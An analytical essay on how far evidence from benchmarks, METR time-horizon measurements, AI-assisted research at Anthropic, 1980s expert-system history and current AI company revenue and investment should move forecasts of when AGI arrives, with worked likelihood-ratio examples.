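Tests can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, with automatic tests to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower scores, while seeing problems in training raises them, so nobody can say whether the curve was too high or too low. At least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed,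 so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. As models approached that level, the curve would have flattened even if their coding kept improving.

### How extrapolations have scored

Extrapolating from a seven-month doubling time underestimated progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, though it noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. At the seven-month rate, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the horizon would have reached 40 hours, a working week, in early 2028. If the reports about METR's new tasks are right, it reached 40 hours by September 2026, some 16 months earlier.

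The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. It published its original scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and readers checked it that August in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), after METR had tested GPT-5. The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from about 64% to 85% by the end of that month, but the actual best was 75%. An accelerating curve from the scenario had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see any model reaching eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

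None did, but METR's result of 3 hours 6 minutes, a few months into 2026, was more than seven times GPT-5's. The curve's date was off by several months. The reader was right about 2025 but would have been wrong to conclude that progress had settled into a slower trend. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

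Forecasters who did not extrapolate curves were usually further off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's 2026 panel made a similar mistake about time horizons.

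People close to the companies have underestimated progress too. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

This record supports using trends to forecast benchmark scores for the next year or two, but a forecast that is nearly right about those scores can still greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of tasks that AI can do at work by more than a hundredfold.

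### AI's share of AI research

I. J. Good thought that a clever enough machine would design a better one, but he had no way to observe the process. Companies now measure how much AI contributes to their own research, and this is the only kind of evidence with no earlier counterpart.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Its own models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own work could distort the whole series. Two data points also fit very different curves. An S-curve passes 90% by February 2027, while a straight line reaches 100% around February 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated the data to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

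The share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic said in an August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

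The public evidence for METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

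Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause it, but research has other inputs. The 1.4 figure fits the catching-up explanation fairly well, though METR also thinks other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would have the same effect.

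Staff estimates are much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave this very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that AI tools had at least doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

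METR also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on a company's own reports. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the other models achieved little or nothing. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The best models therefore did about as well as people on small budgets but worse than people on larger ones. These two models were not the newest, and a heavily optimised program leaves little room for easy gains, but the result is still far from a machine that redesigns itself.

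iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers similarly said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

A forecaster of AGI needs to know whether the speed-up will sustain itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Suppose a gain of five index points lets AI contribute enough to produce another six in the same time, with the same amount of compute. The next round then produces more than six, and progress keeps accelerating. If the five points lead to only four more, each round is smaller than the last and the acceleration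 fades. Almost any measured speed-up is consistent with either case, because the first round makes progress faster in both.

Davidson concluded that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. He argued that the twofold speed-up rules out the view that extra research labour doesn't help at all when the supply of compute is fixed. Compute could still become the limit later, once AI has taken over most of the labour and researchers are waiting for experiments to run. METR saw no sign of such a limit within the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

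## Revenue and investment in the 1980s and now

AI first became a sizeable business in the 1980s. Companies built and sold rule-based expert systems, and governments and investors spent heavily on them until the market collapsed late in the decade. Today's forecasters cite revenue as evidence, and the earlier boom can help test how strong that evidence is.

### How an expert system works

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. The first rule below is close to one of MYCIN's, and the second is invented to keep the example short.

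1. If the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then it is streptococcus, with certainty 0.7.
2. If the patient recently had a streptococcal throat infection, then the organism is streptococcus, with certainty 0.4.

The program worked backward from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism, it found every rule that could help identify it and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. If both rules applied, the second removed 40% of the doubt that the first had left, so the combined certainty was 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. If the doctor was only 80% sure about the chains, the first rule counted for 0.56 and the total fell to 0.74.

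Programmers kept the rules separate from the "engine" that applied them, so they could replace the medical rules with rules about lungs or machinery. The engine was general, but all the competence was in the rules, and specialists had to supply a new set for every field.

MYCIN chose treatments for ten meningitis cases at about a specialist's level. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that they had given the cases to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty and several less experienced people. Eight outside experts then rated the proposed treatments without knowing who or what had proposed them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty members. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80.

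Hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use. A doctor had to spend perhaps half an hour typing answers to its questions, patients' records were mostly on paper, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake.

### The boom

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as collections of parts, and its orders often lacked a cable or a power supply. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later called XCON, to check each order, add what was missing and work out how the parts fitted together. In their standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig estimate that R1 was saving DEC $40 million a year by 1986.

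By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. Nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. The AI industry, which included makers of robots, vision systems and specialised computers, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, at least doubling each year on average.

DuPont's systems saved an estimated $10 million a year in total. If all of that came from the 100 in use, they saved an average of about $100,000 each. R1's savings, the most famous figure of the boom, were 400 times as large, so a company that expected its own expert system to perform like R1 would usually have been disappointed.

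Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would draw logical conclusions very quickly. Its planners hoped that people could talk to these computers in ordinary language. American companies responded by forming the research consortium that first housed Cyc, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut in the 1970s.

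### Why the boom ended

Rules were expensive to maintain. R1 grew from fewer than 800 rules to about 6,200 by 1987. Because DEC kept introducing new products, its staff expected to change about half of the rules every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. Any change could also disrupt other rules, and the number of pairs that might interact grew from about 320,000 with 800 rules to about 19 million with 6,200.

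The systems were also brittle, failing badly just outside their field. Douglas Lenat, who started Cyc to fix this problem, liked to point out that a medical program asked about a rusty old car might diagnose measles. An expert system could not detect that a question made no sense, because its only knowledge was in its rules.

Revenue fell most sharply in hardware. Many developers ran their programs on Lisp machines, which were built for the programming language that AI researchers preferred and typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 ordinary workstations and desktop computers could do the same work for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Revenue therefore fell in this part of the industry even though the programs had not got worse.

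Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its engineers had built fast parallel computers for logical inference, but ordinary computers had improved so much that few people wanted the parallel machines. The Japanese government offered the project's software free to anyone.

### Narrow products and the 1984 warning

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products, not machines with general intelligence. He quotes the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who remembered thinking at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that programs that captured an expert's decisions seemed close. A 1982 Fortune article opened with the question of whether AI was close to a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

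Senior researchers were uneasy about the boom while it was still growing. In the 1982 article Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment. Two years later Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) chaired a panel on the danger of an "AI winter". He described deep unease among people who had worked in the field for more than about four years, and urged his colleagues to prevent a collapse by disciplining themselves and educating the public. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank told Fortune that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

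Hardly anyone forecast AGI during the expert-system boom of the 1980s, so critics who count the boom as a second wave of failed AGI forecasts are mostly wrong. The few people who did forecast AGI, such as Hans Moravec, relied on trends in computer hardware.

But during the boom, the AI industry's sales grew several-hundredfold in eight years without bringing general intelligence noticeably closer, so rapid revenue growth does not by itself show that AGI is near. A program's commercial value can also differ greatly from its ability. MYCIN matched specialists on difficult medical cases but earned nothing, while R1, which checked parts lists, saved DEC a lot of money. R1 succeeded because DEC handled many similar orders, had exact rules for fitting parts together, and lost a lot of money when it made mistakes.

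### Revenue now

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic calculates its run rate from usage fees over the latest 28 days and subscription fees for one month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. The first two figures in the table come from Patience (2026), *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the July figure from Bloomberg News, and the last two from Anthropic's share-sale filing.

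| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | about 40% |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | about 17% |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | about 5% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | about 14% |

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is probably more than the whole AI industry sold in all of 1988, and Anthropic has grown several times faster than that industry did.

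OpenAI's recent record is less impressive because its revenue growth stalled after a strong third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, puts the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) reports that the company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses.

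These numbers warrant some caution. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, $20 billion more than the figure the company gave investors that month. The company's figure fits the quarterly results much better. If revenue totaled $10 billion over three months and grew steadily by 50% in that time, the annual run rate at the end would be about $49 billion.

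The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. Growth rates are therefore safer to compare than totals. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint suggests that these customers included rival AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers, and their spending is a poor indication of demand from the rest of the economy.

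Customers may also be paying less than the service costs. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its adjusted operating margin was −109%, meaning it spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. Much of that spending presumably goes to developing future models, so the margin doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each answer. But it is unclear how much people would buy at a price that covered all of OpenAI's costs.

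Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it returned to an operating loss, but of only $567 million. About $94.3 billion of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflects their rise in value as the company became more valuable.

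Use has also spread widely. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. No expert system had nearly that many users. The contrast is smaller among businesses. The US Census Bureau found that the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, and adoption has grown since then. But in the late 1980s, nearly every major corporation was using or investigating expert systems, and the industry still collapsed.

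### From revenue to a date

Some forecasters do extrapolate revenue. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled in six months to $2 billion in February 2024. He calculated that, at that pace, a big technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. The same pace would have taken OpenAI to about $90 billion at the end of November 2026, when its actual run rate was $50 billion. This is fairly good for a rough extrapolation over almost three years, since OpenAI's revenue still grew 25-fold.

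Turning such a trend into a date for AGI requires a threshold, as with compute and benchmark trends. According to a 2024 report by The Information, Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed on one for their contract, defining AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. The oil company Saudi Aramco made more than that in 2022 alone, so profit on that scale does not require general intelligence. Such a definition may be useful for deciding when a contract ends, but it is a poor measure of what a system can do.

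Even with a much higher threshold, such as a run rate of $10 trillion (about 8% of the world's annual output), the forecast date would depend heavily on which part of Anthropic's revenue record the forecaster extrapolated.

| Growth that continues | Yearly growth | Run rate reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | October 2028 |
| October 2026 | 4.9-fold | November 2029 |
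| August and September 2026 | 1.7-fold | December 2035 |

The seven-year spread comes entirely from measurements made within about a year.

One company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slow third quarter partly to its own disappointing models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's slowdown was therefore probably a sign that AI as a whole was improving. Combining the two companies' revenue removes some of this effect. The total grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, about the same rate as each company's revenue separately.

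Price cuts are another reason that neither a boom nor a slump in sales reliably measures what AI systems can do. If a company halves its price and customers use twice as much, revenue stays the same while AI does twice as much work. If a better model leads rivals to cut prices, progress could even reduce total revenue. Similarly, the Lisp machine makers lost customers to cheaper computers.

Repeat sales show that customers find current systems useful for the tasks they already hand over, but not how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, which AGI's date depends on.

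### Investment as a forecast

Investors have to think about the future, so their spending might contain information that current sales don't. Sarma and colleagues call the capital spending of large technology companies an implicit forecast. They compare the more than $300 billion a year that a few companies spend with the roughly $500 million spent over a decade on Cyc, which they consider the most ambitious single project of the 1980s. The Cyc figure looks too high for a project that used about 2,000 person-years over four decades, but a lower figure would widen the gap. The $300 billion figure is out of date, since companies now spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

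The same review gives reasons not to treat this money as independent confirmation. The companies that invest the most money often also make the boldest forecasts. A company may also invest because it fears the consequences of a competitor reaching AGI first, even if it thinks that unlikely. The largest technology companies also have few other places to put so much money.

The 1980s are a clear example of the second reason. The American consortium and the British programme were responses to Japan's announcement, so much of the American and British money depended on Japan's judgment, which turned out to be wrong. An observer in 1984 who counted three countries investing in intelligent computers could have mistaken this for broad agreement that such machines were coming.

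Forecasts now directly influence investment. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Anyone who buys the shares because they expect that plan to succeed is relying on the forecast, so the purchase can't be evidence for it.

Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. The Business Times lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. Anthropic has signed large computing contracts with several of them. A supplier that expects to get some of its money back as orders takes a smaller risk than an outside investor who puts in the same amount.

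A very high valuation does not require AGI either. Anthropic was valued at about $1.4 trillion at the top of its price range, counting shares reserved for employees and others. If its run rate tripled from $81 billion to about $240 billion and it kept a quarter of that as profit, it would earn about $60 billion a year. The valuation would then be about 23 times profits, which is ordinary for a large and successful technology company. An investor could think that price fair while expecting AI to remain a very good tool for programmers and office workers.

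The companies' promises to buy computing power can be checked the same way. Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, but Observer reports that only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, less than its current revenue run rate. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its run rate. OpenAI needs rapid growth or a great deal of new funding to meet its commitments, but growing fourfold would require much less than AGI.

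Optimistic forecasts can also help bring about the progress they predict, because they attract money for chips, and more chips produce better models. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which chip companies used as a shared schedule because they expected to fall behind if they missed it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast fulfilled this way is still correct, but this works only if spending can buy the result. Chip makers knew roughly what the next step required, whereas the Fifth Generation planners had a schedule and a budget but lacked the ideas they needed.

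The effect also works in reverse. According to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, the news about OpenAI's flat revenue contributed to a sell-off in which South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% in a day. If investors lost confidence for longer, companies would find it harder to pay for the growth in compute that many AGI forecasts assume. Forecasts, investment and compute therefore tend to rise and fall together, so they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as highly robust in a table meant to judge how consistent and independent each signal is. That rating is hard to reconcile with their own account of how forecasts and investment reinforce each other.

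### The missing productivity gains

The commentator Richard Hanania argued in late 2026 that people in the AI industry have made two predictions. He thinks they were clearly right that AI would improve very quickly. They also predicted that it would transform the world, and he asks where the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life are. He finds it more puzzling that the second prediction has so far failed, given that the first succeeded.

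Research on earlier models supports his description of the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite work by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard as evidence that AI's effects on the labour market remain small. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations to payroll records and found that chatbots had essentially no effect on earnings or hours, although workers said the tools saved them about 3% of their time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies had agents that could work alone for hours, so they can't show what is happening now.

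The usual reply is that powerful technologies spread slowly. At first, factories often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and laid out factories around the flow of work. On this view, companies are still attaching AI to old ways of working.

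Sarma and colleagues point out that the comparison with electricity has limits. A company can send new software to its customers at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help companies install it. The comparison works best for tools that people have to build their work around. A firm doesn't have to redesign its office before hiring an accountant, and AGI should be more like an accountant than an electric motor. If so, the delay should shrink as AI approaches AGI, and long delays today are a sign that current systems still need a lot of help from people.

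A simpler answer to Hanania is that AI sales are still small compared with the economy. At their latest run rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $131 billion a year, or 0.11% of the world's annual output of $118 trillion. Even if customers gained three dollars for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be about 0.3% of output, which economists would struggle to see in the statistics, particularly since it built up over several years. But if the two companies' revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace for another two years, it would reach about $3 trillion. With the same return to customers, the benefit would be more than 7% of today's world output, which economists could hardly miss.

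## How far the evidence should move a forecast

Evidence supports a forecast only if it is more probable when the forecast is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which for AGI is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI is near divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is far off. Rapid growth in compute, benchmark scores and revenue is strong evidence that AGI is near if such growth would be unusual with AGI fifty years away, but it is not evidence if the growth would be equally likely in both cases.

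### A worked example

A forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within twenty years (all numbers here are invented). She imagines 100 possible worlds, 20 where AGI arrives in that time and 80 where it comes later or never. Then she sees an impressive new result, of a kind that would turn up in 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. That leaves 12 worlds from the first group and 40 from the second, so her forecast rises to 12/52, or 23%. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2.

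Suppose instead that the evidence would appear in 80% of the near worlds and 20% of the far ones, a ratio of 4. Then 16 near worlds and 16 far ones match the evidence, and her forecast rises to 50%.

The calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.2 gives 0.3, or a 23% chance, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1, or a 50% chance.

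The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who started at 20% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 to agree with them. Whether that person should barely move or accept a fairly short timeline depends on whether the ratio is nearer 1 or 4, and nobody can measure it directly.

### What a demonstration is worth

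Most demonstrations have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Somebody had to write a program like the Logic Theorist before anyone could build human-level AI, so its success was likely whether human-level AI was 20 years away or 100. Researchers also try many things and announce the ones that work, so some impressive result is almost certain in any busy year.

A demonstration is stronger evidence when sceptics predicted it wouldn't happen. In their 2022 forecasts, AI experts gave AI's gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. This is decent evidence that the experts understood AI's progress in mathematics better, but the result did little to settle when AGI will arrive. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the experts' median date for AGI was three years later than the superforecasters'.

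A success can also remove one reason for doubt and leave the others. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought no program could understand his sentence about the box in the pen, and language models proved him wrong. Anyone who expected AGI to take a long time for that reason should have changed their forecast a lot, but someone who expected the same because machines can't run a research project had much less reason to change theirs.

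### What a measured trend is worth

The argument for a high likelihood ratio is that people can see when a trend fails. If AGI is far off because each step is much harder than the last, the trend should slow, so every year that it holds is evidence against that explanation. A group that tests one leading model after another also has less freedom than the early optimists had to choose which successes to report.

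However, the curves could also stay straight when AGI is far off, because the tests leave out abilities that AGI needs. How much the trend should move a forecast depends on how likely that is. The table starts from the same invented 20% and assumes, for simplicity, that the curves always stay straight if AGI is near.

| Far worlds in which the curves stay straight anyway | Likelihood ratio | Chance of AGI within twenty years |
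|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 22% |

More years of the same trend add little evidence that AGI is near. Once the forecaster has ruled out the scenarios where the trend would have slowed by now, she would expect it to continue whether AGI is near or far. If she started at 20% and doubled her odds every year for four years, she would reach 80%, though the evidence supports only 33%.

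The historian Henry Adams made an extreme version of this mistake. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he based a general law of acceleration on the rate at which coal extraction was doubling in 1904. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Coal output would have grown in much the same way whether or not thought was about to accelerate without limit, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

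The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, would put themselves in or below the table's last row. They compare AI to electricity, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they say they expect it to change society slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should therefore change how much anyone believes their view. But straight curves should have had a large effect on people who thought that progress in deep learning was about to stall.

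The same data can therefore reasonably move two people's forecasts by different amounts. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AI's future is mostly about how technology changes over time and much less about technical facts. This seems right for the last row of the table, but the first row is about whether a curve will bend, which people can check.

### Forecasting the next few years without dating AGI

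A middle position is that the new evidence supports forecasts of what AI systems will do in the next few years, but not forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Recent forecasts of AI's capabilities have a good record. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They add that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. For example, he expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been. Early in 2026, a RAND review by Sarma and colleagues estimated that if the recent acceleration lasted, AI could carry out week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027. According to reports in the autumn, GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks of about that length.

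Every forecast date for AGI depends on a threshold at which models are expected to become AGI, and nobody has tested any of the proposed thresholds. A forecaster with the wrong one may not find out until models pass it without becoming AGI, or until AGI arrives before they reach it. The data also can't show how much the missing abilities matter. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

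Narayanan also gives a reason why the missing abilities might not improve along with the rest. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn this on the job in real organisations. A travel-booking agent, for example, would have to encounter the odd problems that real travellers have. If so, laboratory results could keep improving while the ability to do whole jobs grew only as fast as companies let AI practise them. Cotra asked whether better models might apply what they learn in fields where data is easy to collect to other fields, which would make this limit much weaker.

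Sarma and colleagues reach a similar middle position by reviewing forecasting methods, but give no date of their own. They trace the range of expert opinion to three disagreements: whether scaling up current methods is enough for AGI, how fast AI would then improve itself, and how fast it would spread through the economy. They also rate how consistent and independent the main signals are.

| Signal | Rating |
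|---|---|
| Growth in compute | high |
| Capital investment | high |
| Forecasts moving earlier | high |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | low |

According to the review, a signal rated "high" may still predict the date of AGI poorly. Compute growth, for example, can be perfectly consistent and still have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would barely change a forecast.

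Forecasts of specific dates get a low rating partly because AGI hasn't arrived, so there are no resolved forecasts to score. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. The review finds no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the field or superforecasters' general forecasting skill matters more for forecasting AGI.

The review also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts. This doesn't affect the argument about resolved forecasts, which depends only on AGI not having arrived.

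Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that predicting a date for AGI is useful. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that if a company announced AGI, by whatever definition, nobody would need to act differently. They also think we might not recognize AGI even after someone had built it. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests that people who expect a sudden change should instead name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research. Forecasters would still need to guess when a trend will reach that milestone, but outsiders would have a better chance of telling whether they were right.

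### An uncertain threshold can also mean sooner

Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't mean that AGI is a long way off, because a forecast can be wrong in either direction. Cotra's 2020 forecast, for example, now looks about twenty years too late. People often assume that because a model might be wrong, everything will stay normal, which Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong wholesale.

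Uncertainty about the threshold for AGI is a poor reason to dismiss short timelines, but it isn't a strong reason to expect them either. The threshold must be above what AI systems already do, or AGI would be here, but it could be any distance above that. Someone who was sure AGI would arrive around 2050 and begins to doubt the threshold should give a higher chance to the next ten years, and also to the next century. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 can hardly move the forecast earlier, so the same doubt should mostly move it later.

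Forecasters who take the middle position should therefore still give probabilities. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, they should spread those probabilities over a wide range of dates that includes the next few years.

### Several kinds of evidence or one

Compute, benchmark scores and revenue are connected reasons to expect AGI. Companies buy chips to train better models, better models earn higher scores and more revenue, and the revenue helps pay for more chips. A forecaster who treats the three as independent will count some of the same evidence more than once.

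Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three kinds of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 on its own. Multiplying all three gives 4.1, which raises a 20% forecast to 51%. If all three are effects of the same spending, only one counts, and the forecast rises to 29%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. A forecaster should judge each new piece of evidence by how much it favours AGI arriving soon, given what she already knows. She might start by giving compute a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Benchmark scores add something because more compute didn't have to produce better models, so she might give them 1.3. Revenue adds a little more because customers test models in ways that benchmarks don't, so she might give it 1.1. The product is about 2.3, which raises her forecast to 36%.

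There is some evidence that different measures of AI progress can move separately. According to the blog Second Thoughts, when the AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario, the revenue of leading companies was at 80% of the prediction, but uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17%. The overall grade of 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. If all these measures simply reflected spending, the figures should have been closer together. Uplift, the weakest figure, also had the most direct bearing on whether AI would soon take over AI research. METR has since estimated a much larger speed-up at Anthropic, so the gap in uplift may have narrowed.

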